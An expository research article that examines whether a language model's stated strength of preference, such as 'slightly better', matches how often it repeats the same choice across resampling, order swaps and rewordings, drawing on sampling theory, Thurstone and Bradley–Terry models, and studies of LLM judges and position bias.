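# Calibration between a language model's stated strength of preference and how often it makes the same choice

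## What is being compared when a model says one option is "slightly better"?

When a large language model compares two options, it tends to say how close they are, calling one "clearly better" or "slightly better", or the two "a toss-up". The model may choose differently when asked again, so how often it repeats a choice is a second indication of closeness. Calibration here means that the model's stated strength of preference matches how consistently it chooses.

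A teacher shows a model two student essays, A and B, and asks which is better. The model writes that A is slightly better. The teacher then asks the same question 20 more times, each time in a new conversation.

Suppose the model picks essay A every time it is asked. In that sense the choice wasn't close, but "slightly better" may still be a fair description of the essays, because the model can be very certain which essay is better even when the gap in quality (the margin) is small. A teacher who took "slightly" to mean that the model could easily have picked the other essay would be wrong.

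Now suppose the model picks A 11 times and B 9 times. A fair coin gives 11 or more heads in 20 tosses about 41% of the time, so the first verdict was close to chance, and on another try the model might well have written that B was slightly better. If anything, "slightly" is too strong here, and "a toss-up" would have been more useful to the teacher. But a teacher who asks only once sees the same sentence in both cases.

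Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran a fairly similar test on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 compared two other models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts, using labels that included "slightly better" and "significantly better", and Yorke then repeated the comparison under the same conditions. An average of 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome (a win for either model or a tie) between runs. Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. Yorke had chosen two models with similar scores, so close calls were common.

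Two or three runs per prompt are too few to measure a frequency like 11 in 20. Nobody appears to have published a study comparing the words a model uses for the strength of its preferences with such frequencies, so much of the relevant evidence comes from related measurements.

### How a model draws an answer

A language model builds its answer step by step, each time adding a token, which can be a whole word or part of one. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four possible next tokens, in which scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of roughly 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The software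 would draw the top-scoring token most often, but it would draw a different one more than a third of the time.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens these probabilities. The software divides every score by the temperature, T, before applying softmax. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 lifts the top token from 64% to 87%, and raising it to 2 drops that token to 45%. For a choice between just two tokens, A and B, with scores $z_A$ and $z_B$, the formula reduces to

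$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_A-z_B)/T}}$$

A score gap of 0.2 between the essays gives A a 55% probability of being chosen at T = 1, which is the 11-in-20 case. The same gap gives 60% at T = 0.5 and 88% at T = 0.1, and A's probability approaches 100% as T approaches zero. Only the temperature has changed, and chatbot users usually can't see that setting. Because the frequency depends on the temperature, a single phrase like "slightly better" can't match it at every temperature.

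The two-token formula applies when a model answers with only a letter. Many models write some reasoning first, and each sampled word changes the probabilities of the words after it. An opening remark about A's structure can sway the verdict, where another run would have opened with B's evidence. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much uncertainty remains in the final verdict. They had GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, rank pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a dataset with human preference labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the model's verdict distribution averaged 0.114 when it answered immediately and 0.012 when it explained itself first. They interpret this as the model committing to one of several lines of reasoning it could have written.

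If that's right, near-certainty at the final token depends on the reasoning that came before it, and a second run may produce different reasoning. Yorke's reruns fit this. When GPT-4.1 reasoned before giving its verdict, 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun, depending on the setup, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% when it returned only the label. The label-only instructions also differed in other ways and produced far more ties, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

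In practice, a model's answers vary even at temperature zero, when the software takes the highest-scoring token at every step. For the 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a version of Qwen3, an openly available model, and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same all 1,000 times. After that, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

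The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can come out slightly different when the order of addition changes, and on a shared server that order depends on how many requests it is handling at once. When the engineers kept the order constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

A rounding error of this size can change the choice only when two tokens have nearly equal scores, as A and B may when the essays are close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also describes how numerical noise can reorder token probabilities, especially those in the middle of the range, and so change which token the model outputs.

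Setting the temperature to zero seems to remove more of the variation in some models than in others. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models 29 comparisons, 50 times each at temperature 1, and measured the flip rate, the share of trials that don't give the most common verdict. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature zero, with 10 trials each, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, though one comparison still had a flip rate of 50% for GPT-4.1-mini. These are old, cheap models and the 29 pairs were deliberately competitive, so flip rates may be different for current systems.

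### What the question allows, and what counts as asking again

A *forced choice* is a question that must be answered with one of two options, with no tie. One prompt in *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for models that act as judges, has this form: "Which is better, Output (a) or Output (b)?" A *graded verdict* is a choice with a strength label attached. The prompt that Yorke reused comes from *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the Arena-Hard benchmark. It offers five labels: significantly better or slightly better for either side, and a tie. It doesn't define "slightly", either as an amount of quality or as a probability.

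A single forced choice doesn't show how close the two options are for a model, because the model has to pick one whether or not it has much of a preference. The two models Yagubyan tested also scored each response separately on a 10-point scale, and the average gap between paired responses was only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. Yet when asked to compare the responses directly, the same models usually named a winner, even though they could have called a tie. Yagubyan concludes that direct comparison leads models to name a winner even when their preference is weak or absent.

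*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It examined 3,662 pairs that a judge had scored as tied although the study's reference ranking put one response ahead. When asked to compare the two responses directly, the judge picked a winner 97.9% of the time, and its accuracy was 78.5%, well above chance. At least some of the ties therefore came from a scale too coarse to register the judge's preference, so how close two options appear depends partly on how the judge is asked.

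*Stated strength* is how much better the model says one option is than the other, whether it uses a fixed label, its own words or a number. *Choice frequency* is the share of repeated trials in which the model picks a given option, so 11 picks out of 20 is a choice frequency of 55%.

"Repeated" can mean three things here. *Resampling* means giving the model the identical prompt again and drawing a new answer. *Rephrasing* means asking the same question in different words. An *order swap* means presenting the same two options in reverse order, which exposes position bias, a tendency to pick the option in a particular position.

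Resampling, swapping the order and rephrasing the question can give very different frequencies for the same pair of essays. If a model picks essay A in 20 of 20 resamples only because A comes first, it will pick B 20 times out of 20 when the essays are swapped. Resampling alone would suggest a very strong preference, but the frequency over both orders is 50%. Rephrasing can matter nearly as much. Yagubyan tried two equivalent wordings on 10 questions with both models, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. More resamples of a single wording would not have revealed this. The teacher presumably cares about the essays, not their order or the wording of the question, so a frequency taken over all these variations is closer to what "slightly better" should describe.

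### Repeating a choice and being right

None of this shows whether A is the better essay. One of Yorke's programming prompts included three worked examples, so both submissions could be run against them. One passed all three and the other failed all three. GPT-4.1 gave a decisive win to the failing submission, then reversed its verdict when Yorke repeated the run about three months later. If it had chosen the failing submission every time, it would have been consistent but still wrong.

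A model's stated strength of preference can accurately describe its consistency even when its choices are wrong. If a model picks the worse essay 20 times out of 20 and reports that it would almost never choose otherwise, its report is accurate. The same report would be inaccurate from a model that picked the better essay 12 times out of 20, even though most of its choices were right. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) can easily separate consistency from correctness because it uses multiple-choice tests, where repeated answers can be compared with each other and with an answer key. Essay comparisons often have no correct answer to check against.

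Researchers often compare a model's verdicts with human opinion instead, which measures something different. When Wang and colleagues report a model's accuracy, they mean how often it prefers the response that people preferred. For MT-Bench, they computed this only on the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons where the human judges were unanimous. That's reasonable for measuring accuracy, but it drops the pairs on which people split, where a verdict of "slightly better" would be most natural.

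A model that gives the same verdict consistently may still disagree with other models or with people. Yagubyan's two models each gave their own most common verdict about 86% of the time, but those verdicts matched on only 22 of the 29 comparisons. On the other seven, at most one model's most common verdict can match a given human verdict.

### Who relies on the words

People who ask a model for advice mostly ask once, so they can't see how often it would make the same choice. The wording is their only guide to whether it would recommend the same option again. Someone weighing two job offers may follow their own inclination if the model calls one "slightly better", but defer to the model if it calls one "clearly better".

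Developers are in much the same position at a larger scale when they use models as judges to rank other models, flag responses for safety review and label training data. Yorke notes that such pipelines typically make one call per item. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) describes a common procedure for choosing training data, in which a judge scores candidate responses and developers train on the top fraction. In one version, developers convert each verdict into a win probability, such as 0.88 for "much better" and 0.5 for a tie. The same formula gives 0.73 for "slightly better". That figure is a scoring convention, and the procedure doesn't check whether the judge would pick the same response 73% of the time.

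Yagubyan estimates that a majority vote needs 11 trials, on average, to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. If "slightly better" reliably marked the unstable verdicts, these developers could save money by repeating only those comparisons and making one call for each of the others.

Some researchers read a model's written reasoning as an account of how it reached its choice. On that reading, a sentence such as "this is close, but A's argument is tighter" is a claim about the model as well as about the essays. Most claims of that sort are hard to check from outside, but this one can be tested, at least if "close" means that the choice could have gone the other way. The test is to repeat the question many times and count how often the model picks each essay.

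## How often should a model pick an option it calls only slightly better?

Someone offered either $101 or $100 would take the $101 every time, and would probably agree that it's only slightly better. The choice is easy because the options differ only in amount. Similarly, a model that uses "slightly better" to describe how much better essay A is can choose A every time.

Language models also seem to get the order right when options differ only in amount. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had models choose between outcomes, such as saving various numbers of people from one country, and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. Within a country, religion or animal species, the estimated value nearly always rose with the number saved. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when the orders match exactly, averaged 0.9998 across 21 combinations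 of model and topic. That figure covers only the order of the estimates, so a model may still have sometimes picked the smaller number.

"Slightly better" can also express how sure someone is. A teacher who has read two essays twice and still wavers might call essay A slightly better, meaning only that she leans towards it. A model that uses the phrase this way would probably split its choices, picking A perhaps 12 or 13 times out of 20.

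A model that is 60% confident that A is better than B will pick A in 20 trials out of 20 if it always follows that estimate. A gambler who knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time does the same by betting on heads at every toss. The model's uncertainty will split its choices between A and B only if its judgement changes from one trial to the next. Sampling makes that likely, since a new run can produce new reasoning, but doesn't guarantee it.

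### Does the comparison rest on a confusion?

One could object that a mismatch between stated strength and choice frequency doesn't prove the model is miscalibrated, because stated strength describes the essays and choice frequency describes the model. Similarly, a hiker who calls one hill slightly taller than another isn't predicting how often she would say so again.

This justifies calling an essay "slightly better" and picking it 20 times out of 20. Calling an essay "clearly better" but picking it only 11 times out of 20 is much harder to justify, because in the other 9 trials the model picked the essay it had called clearly worse. The gap in quality may be large, but the model evidently can't detect it reliably.

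The objection is also weaker when a model compares many pairs. Small margins are easier to misjudge than large ones, so across 200 pairs of essays, the model should on average choose less consistently when it labels one essay "slightly better" than when it labels one "clearly better". This would be *rank agreement*, in which stronger words go with higher choice frequencies. Calibration also requires the exact percentages to match the words, which a statement of margin alone gives no reason to expect.

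Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by asking two questions, one about how much better A is and one about how sure the model is that A is better. They can also ask for a predicted frequency: "If I asked you this 20 times in separate conversations, how many times would you choose A?" They can then compare the answer directly with the count, and a model that predicts 10 but picks A 20 times has made a mistake. The question has to specify whether the order of the options and the wording will change between trials.

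Users hardly ever ask a model to predict how often it would choose an option. A model might predict its own choices well and still use "slightly" loosely in ordinary advice, so testing its predictions could miss the problem that matters to the teacher.

### From a margin to a frequency

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a "law of comparative judgment" that connects margins to frequencies. It treats each judgement as a noisy measurement. Every time someone considers essay A, its value comes out a little higher or lower, following a bell curve around some average, and the same happens with B. The person picks whichever essay comes out higher on that occasion. The probability of picking A is then

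$$P(A \succ B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average values, or utilities, of the two options. The standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ measure how much each option's value varies between occasions. The function $\Phi$ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. For example, $\Phi(0)$ is 50%, $\Phi(1)$ is about 84% and $\Phi(2)$ is about 98%.

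The top of the fraction is the margin and the bottom is the noise. With a margin of 1 and both standard deviations at 1, the person picks A 76% of the time. If the margin stays at 1, doubling both standard deviations lowers this to 64% and cutting them to 0.25 raises it to 99.8%, so the margin alone doesn't determine the frequency.

This version of the formula fails for $101 and $100 because it assumes that the two values vary independently. Someone may care more about money on some days than on others, but both amounts gain value together, so $101 is still worth more. The general version subtracts $2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B$ under the square root, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two values. With a small margin of 0.1 and both standard deviations at 1, the person picks A 53% of the time if $\rho$ is 0, 76% if it is 0.99, and 99% if it is 0.999.

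If two copies of an essay differ only by one corrected spelling mistake, a model could reasonably call the corrected copy "slightly better" and choose it every time, as with the two sums of money. Essays that argue for different conclusions in different styles have much less in common, so a model that calls one of them slightly better should more often split its choices between the two.

Bradley and Terry proposed a simpler formula in 1952:

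$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

The utilities of the two options are $u_A$ and $u_B$, and $e$ is the constant, about 2.718. The formula has no separate noise term because its units of utility already account for noise. If the utilities are equal, the model has a 50% chance of picking each option. Its chance of picking the option with higher utility is 73% if the gap is 1, 88% if the gap is 2 and 95% if the gap is 3. Developers who score "slightly better" as a 73% chance of winning are in effect assuming a gap of 1.

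When a model answers with only a letter, the sampling temperature divides the logit gap between the two letters. With a gap of 1, the model picks the favored letter 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 100% at zero. The model usually has no information about the temperature. If it predicted "about 73%", that would be right at temperature 1 and wrong at 0.5, although its evaluation of the essays is the same in both cases.

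"Slightly better" therefore doesn't correspond to a particular percentage. A model should pick an option it calls "slightly better" more than 50% of the time. For similar kinds of pairs at the same temperature, it should pick that option less often than one it calls "clearly better".

### Evidence from people

Psychologists have measured margin and certainty separately in people. De Martino, Fleming and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence in value-based choice*, had 20 hungry volunteers choose between pairs of snacks to eat later. After each choice, they rated their confidence that they had picked the better snack. At the end they bid for every snack, under rules that gave them a reason to bid the most they were willing to pay. The difference between two bids serves as the margin, and the confidence rating as the certainty.

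Volunteers chose the snack with the higher bid more reliably when the difference in bids was larger, as both formulas predict. But that difference accounted for only 17.7% of the variation in confidence on average. Apart from the effect of that difference, choices followed the bids more closely when confidence was high.

Volunteers saw each pair of snacks twice, with the positions swapped, and reversed 14.7% of their choices the second time. Their initial confidence, in arbitrary units, averaged 211 for choices they later reversed and 340 for choices they repeated. Confidence still predicted reversals after De Martino and colleagues accounted for the difference in bids.

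They explain the loose link between margin and confidence with a "race model". Evidence for each snack builds up, with some randomness, until one of the two totals reaches a threshold. The person chooses that snack, and their confidence is the size of its lead at that moment. Two races between the same snacks can end with different leads, even though the difference in value is the same. Someone may therefore feel unsure about one decision even if they usually prefer the chosen snack by a wide margin.

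*Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions* (Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2017) also found that low confidence predicted changes of mind. The effect was largest among participants whose confidence reports were most accurate. High-confidence choices also formed fewer circular patterns, such as preferring crisps to nuts, nuts to chocolate, and chocolate to crisps.

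These results support the idea that, at least in people, choices are more consistent when stated certainty is higher. They can't establish calibration, because presenting a choice only twice is not enough to estimate how often someone would repeat it, and a confidence scale in arbitrary units doesn't correspond to percentages. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, whereas a model in a new conversation has no record of the previous one.

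### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied Thurstone's formula to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked the models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". In most of the experiments, they sampled each prompt 10 times at temperature 1 and combined the answers from both orders of the two outcomes, so a model that always answered "A" counted as evenly split.

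The researchers began with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often. They fitted the formula by adjusting each outcome's $\mu$ and $\sigma$ until the predicted probabilities were as close as possible to the observed choice frequencies. They then picked outcomes with nearly equal averages and few comparisons so far, asked the model to choose between them, and fitted everything again. They repeated this for several rounds, which concentrated the questions on pairs with nearly equal averages.

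The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues found circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Larger models also chose more decisively, with frequencies further from 50%. "Slightly better" may well correspond to a different choice frequency in a small model than in a large one.

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) used the same method on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025. GPT-5.1 compared 144 teaching scenarios in all 10,296 possible pairs, 10 times each. In 92.79% of pairs, the scenario with the higher fitted utility was the one GPT-5.1 picked more often, and 99.78% of the sampled triples had no circular preferences.

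Accuracy here measures only whether the formula predicts which option the model picks more often. If the formula predicts that a model will pick A 55% of the time and the model always picks A, the prediction counts as correct. Mazeika and colleagues scored their predictions the same way. These results are good evidence that the models rank outcomes fairly consistently, but much weaker evidence that the formula correctly predicts how often a model picks each option.

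Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether temperature mattered. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the average utilities they fitted at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99. This doesn't show whether temperature affects how strong a preference looks, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If halving the temperature doubled every gap between utilities, the correlation would still be perfect, but a 73% preference would become an 88% one.

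Fitted utilities could still help with the objection about margins. When a model picks the same option every time, its choice frequency is 100% whether the option's advantage is modest or enormous. A fitted utility can separate these cases because it draws on comparisons with many other outcomes. Researchers could then compare what a model says about margin with the fitted gap, and what it says about certainty with the choice frequency. These experiments don't allow either comparison because the models answered only with letters.

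The $101 problem also arises here. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's utility for an amount $N$ of something often closely followed $a\ln(N)+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants for that good. If $a=1$, going from 100 units to 101 adds only about 0.01 to the utility, which seems about right as a measure of how much better 101 units are. But with standard deviations of 1, Thurstone's formula for independent values converts that margin into a choice frequency of 50.3%, whereas a capable model would presumably take the larger amount nearly every time.

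### More than one ordering

Both formulas also assume that a model has a single ranking of the options, with some noise around it. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven openly available models. For each of four tasks, the models repeatedly compared every pair of 50 items, in both orders and four wordings. The tasks were to pick the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the US city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life.

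The test relies on strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Bradley–Terry predicts 78%. The property holds whenever each option has one utility and the noise is the same for every option. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the models fell short of this minimum and compared the result with simulated choices from a single noisy ranking. For nearly every model and task, the shortfall was larger than noise could explain, and it persisted when they kept the order and wording fixed.

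Some preferences were circular. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The test doesn't rule out as much as Chawla and colleagues suggest. They count Thurstone's formula among the models that must have this property, but Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own standard deviation, and that version can violate the property even when there is only one ranking. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1.1, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. B then beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 64% of the time because A's utility varies so much. Circular preferences are stronger evidence against a single ranking, since under this formula the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

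Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and uses one of them on each trial:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(u_{A,k}-u_{B,k})}}\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of trials that use ranking $k$, $u_{A,k}$ and $u_{B,k}$ are the utilities of A and B in that ranking, and $\alpha_k$ is the share of those trials in which the model picks at random. With one ranking and no random picks, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

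The researchers tested whether the extra rankings helped by repeatedly hiding a fifth of the pairs, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the hidden choices. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking, and the biggest gains were on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. The effective number of rankings went as high as 4.9, though in 9 of the 28 combinations of model and task it was about 1.

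Their explanation doesn't fit one of those nine. A single ranking was enough to describe how Google's Gemma 4 31B answered the moral dilemmas, yet its choices on that task still failed the transitivity test, so something other than multiple rankings must be involved. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could look much like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

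If the rankings are real, a model may not have a single strength of preference to report. DeepSeek-R1 14B, another small open model, ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two rankings that together accounted for 41% of trials. In its most common ranking, Denver came 41st. The model could easily give different answers across trials when asked whether Denver is larger than a city in the middle of the list, even though each of these rankings places the two cities far apart.

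The same can happen with the essays. Suppose A leads by 3 units of utility in one ranking, which the model uses 60% of the time, and trails by 3 in another, which it uses the other 40%. The model would pick A in 59% of trials. A single ranking with a gap of 0.37 would also give 59%, and "slightly better" would then describe both the margin and the frequency well. With two rankings, the model might say "clearly better" in every trial and accurately describe the ranking it was using, but the teacher wouldn't know that the next answer could be the opposite.

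Strength labels could help tell these cases apart. A model with one ranking and a narrow gap should alternate between "A is slightly better", "B is slightly better" and a tie, while a model with two opposed rankings should alternate between "A is clearly better" and "B is clearly better". GPT-4.1 seldom switched winners in Yorke's reruns, which looks more like the narrow gap. However, those reruns used coding and mathematics prompts. Opposed rankings may be more common on moral questions, where a model can apply more than one reasonable standard.

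## How is a model's actual choice frequency measured?

To measure how often a model picks essay A, the teacher keeps the two essays, the model version and the temperature the same in every trial. She asks for the same judgement in two different wordings, and with each wording she puts essay A first in half the trials. She starts a new conversation for every trial.

Suppose she runs 10 trials of each combination and gets these invented counts:

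| | Essay A comes first | Essay B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | picks A 10 times out of 10 | picks A 4 times out of 10 |
| Wording 2 | picks A 9 times out of 10 | picks A 3 times out of 10 |

The model picked essay A in 26 of 40 trials, so its choice frequency is 65%. Order had a large effect: the model picked A 95% of the time when A came first but only 35% when A came second. Wording mattered much less, with A picked 70% of the time under wording 1 and 60% under wording 2. In the 10 trials at the top right, which used wording 1 with A second, the model picked A 4 times and the other essay 6 times. That split comes from resampling alone, because nothing changed between those trials.

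A standard identity divides up the variation. If $p_c$ is the frequency of picking A in combination $c$, $C$ is the number of combinations and $\bar p$ is the overall frequency, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_c p_c(1-p_c)+\frac{1}{C}\sum_c (p_c-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is the variance of a single choice, scored 1 for essay A and 0 for essay B. The first term on the right comes from resampling, and the second comes from order and wording. Here the numbers are 0.2275 = 0.135 + 0.0925. Resampling accounts for 59% of the variance, order for 40% and wording for 1%.

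### Counting the answers

Before counting, the teacher records which essay each answer refers to, since "the first one" means essay A in half the trials and essay B in the rest. Answers to reworded questions may also need this kind of conversion. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked models whether an action was wrong and whether the same action was acceptable. A model that answers "no" to both questions has contradicted itself, even though its two answers look the same.

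Huang and Zhang measured the leaning towards "yes" by summing the model's probabilities of answering "yes" to the two questions and subtracting 1, which gives zero for a consistent model. On moral questions without pushback, the leaning was never more than 6.6 percentage points in either direction. Averaging over both questions cancels this kind of leaning, much as averaging over both orders cancels a position bias. It cancels only part of the leaning if the model already gives the same answer to one of the questions every time.

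Measuring choice frequency also requires a rule for ties. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) follows a common convention and counts a tie as half a win for each side. Under that rule, a model that rates two essays equal 20 times and a model that picks each essay 10 times both score 50%, although only the first answered consistently. Studies should therefore report the share of ties alongside the frequency.

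Some replies can't be counted because they contain no verdict. In one of Ayyagari's pilot experiments, one judge reached the length limit before giving a verdict in about 24% of its replies. Ayyagari found no sign that these failures were concentrated on particular prompts. But if a model writes its longest replies when the options are close, dropping the unfinished ones would make it look more decisive than it is.

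A service may also store its reply to a request and return it if the request is repeated. Ayyagari didn't block this, and notes that any stored replies would have hidden some of the variation. Adding a different meaningless string to each prompt would prevent this, but the prompts would then differ very slightly.

A small number of trials gives only a rough estimate of the true frequency. If the model picks essay A 55% of the time, 20 trials could easily produce anywhere from 7 to 15 picks of it. Reducing the margin of error to 5 percentage points takes about 400 trials. The teacher should also choose in advance which essay to count, because the leading essay's share in a small sample tends to be higher than its true frequency.

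### When the first option always wins

A model that always picks whichever essay comes first will pick each essay 50% of the time when both orders are tested equally often, the same as a model that picks at random.

The averaging has stopped position bias from favoring either essay, but it can't recover the preference the model would have had without the bias. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use a formula that tries to separate the two:

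$$\ln\frac{p_{ijc}}{1-p_{ijc}}=a_jq_i+b_j+\delta_c+\kappa_{jc}+\epsilon_{ijc}$$

Here $p_{ijc}$ is the probability that judge $j$ picks option A from pair $i$ under condition $c$, such as a swapped order. The left side is the log odds, which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as the probability approaches 100%. On the right, $q_i$ is how strongly a panel of judges favors option A, $a_j$ is how closely this judge follows the panel, and $b_j$ is this judge's general leaning towards option A. The condition shifts the log odds by $\delta_c$ for every judge and by a further $\kappa_{jc}$ for this judge, and $\epsilon_{ijc}$ is leftover noise.

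A single judge's position bias can be modeled as a fixed amount added to the log odds of picking essay A when A comes first and subtracted when A comes second. Suppose a model would pick A 73% of the time if position had no effect, which corresponds to log odds of 1. With a bias of 3, the log odds are 4 when A comes first and −2 when A comes second. The model then picks A 98% of the time in one order and 12% in the other, and the average is 55%, much closer to a tie than the original 73%.

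Averaging the log odds instead of the percentages gives 1 again, which recovers the 73%. But this fails for the model that always picks the first essay, because frequencies of 100% and 0% have infinite log odds. The method also works only if position has the same effect in both orders.

The effect of position can reverse from pair to pair. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, gave a range of judges 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench, each in both orders. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, chose by position on 84 of the 337 pairs with usable answers, picking whichever response came first on 36 of them and whichever came second on 48. These two tendencies nearly cancelled out, so the model picked the first response 48.2% of the time overall, which alone would suggest almost no position bias. A researcher therefore has to compare the two orders for each pair.

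#### Indifference or bias?

Mazeika and colleagues counted a model that always answered "A", whichever outcome was listed first, as evenly split, and fitted their utilities on that basis. There is a reasonable case for treating this behavior as indifference, because a model that values two outcomes equally still has to answer a forced choice and could do so by always taking the first option. But the model may have a preference, or might have one if it read the options more carefully, that is overridden by a bias toward the first option. A utility fitted to the averaged choices would then place the two outcomes too close together.

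One way to test whether a model reverses its choices because it is indifferent is to allow ties. Huang, Song and Chen (2026) did this in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, where models compared two edited versions of the same image. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus named a winner about 98% of the time, but reversed 60.9% of its decisions when the images swapped places. The low rate of ties is evidence against indifference, but it isn't decisive, because Yagubyan found that models often name a winner even when they have little preference and a tie is available.

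A model's choices can also be checked against human preferences. On image pairs where people had a clear favorite, Qwen3.5-Plus agreed with them 49.9% of the time when it named a winner, compared with 84.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The edits therefore differed in quality, though Qwen3.5-Plus may have been unable to see the difference. On the pairs where it picked the same winner in both orders, it agreed with people only 36.7% of the time. Indifference can't explain a rate that far below 50%, and Huang and colleagues don't explain it.

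A third approach is to check a model's stated confidence on pairs where its choice depends on the order of the options. Li and colleagues had the judges give a probability for each option. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reversed its choice on 23 pairs when the order changed, and its initial confidence was below 90% on all of them, which is consistent with indifference, or at least weak preference. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reversed its choice on 152 pairs, and its stated confidence was at least 90% on 98 of them. Either position was overriding the strong preferences it reported, or its confidence figures meant very little.

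An average choice frequency of 50% can mean different things in different models, and perhaps for different pairs in one model. Reporting the frequency for each order of the options alongside the average at least distinguishes a model that chooses by position from one whose choices vary at random.

### Reading the frequency from token probabilities

When a model answers with only a letter, researchers can avoid most repeated sampling by reading the token probabilities. A single request can show how often the model would answer "A" and how often "B". Ba and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the possible verdict tokens so that they add up to 1.

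They still need one request for each order. Li and colleagues combine the two as follows:

$$\bar p(A)=\frac{1}{2}\left[p_1(A,B)+1-p_1(B,A)\right]$$

The first term, $p_1(A,B)$, is the probability of picking the first option when A comes first. $p_1(B,A)$ is the probability of picking the first option when B comes first, so subtracting it from 1 gives the probability of picking A. For the model with the strong position bias, the two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.88, and the formula gives 55%.

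Entropy turns this probability into a measure of how close the choice was:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For a choice between two options, entropy is 1 bit when the options are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain to pick one of them. If the model picks one option with a probability of 55%, the entropy is 0.99 bits, and at 90% it is 0.47 bits. Ba and colleagues average the probabilities from a panel of judges, then use entropy to flag the panel's uncertain decisions.

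Entropy doesn't remove the false tie, because a model that always picks the first essay has a 50% probability of picking A when averaged over both orders, which gives the maximum entropy of 1 bit. The teacher can detect this by also computing the entropy within each order and averaging the two values. That average is zero for the model that always picks first, since its choice is completely predictable once the order is known, and 1 bit for a model that chooses by coin toss. For the model that picks A 98% of the time in one order and 12% in the other, the average is about 0.33 bits, while the entropy of its averaged probability is 0.99 bits, so order accounts for roughly two thirds of that entropy.

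Token probabilities match the sampled choice frequency only if the prompt is identical and the answer begins with the verdict. The software must also sample from the full set of tokens at temperature 1, or the researcher must correct for the sampling settings. At temperature 0, for example, the model chooses an option close to 100% of the time even if that option's token probability is only 55%.

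#### Why reasoning changes the method

Token probabilities are much less useful when a model reasons before it answers. The frequency then depends on every line of reasoning the model might have written:

$$P(A)=\sum_r P(r)\,P(A\mid r)$$

Here $P(r)$ is the probability that the model writes the reasoning $r$, and $P(A\mid r)$ is the probability that it chooses A after writing $r$. Wang and colleagues found that little uncertainty remains by the time GPT-4o reaches its verdict.

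Suppose a model's reasoning favors essay A in 55% of trials, and the model then picks whichever essay its reasoning favored with 99% probability. The model will pick A in about 55% of trials, but a researcher who reads the token probability of A at the end of one answer will get either 99% or 1%.

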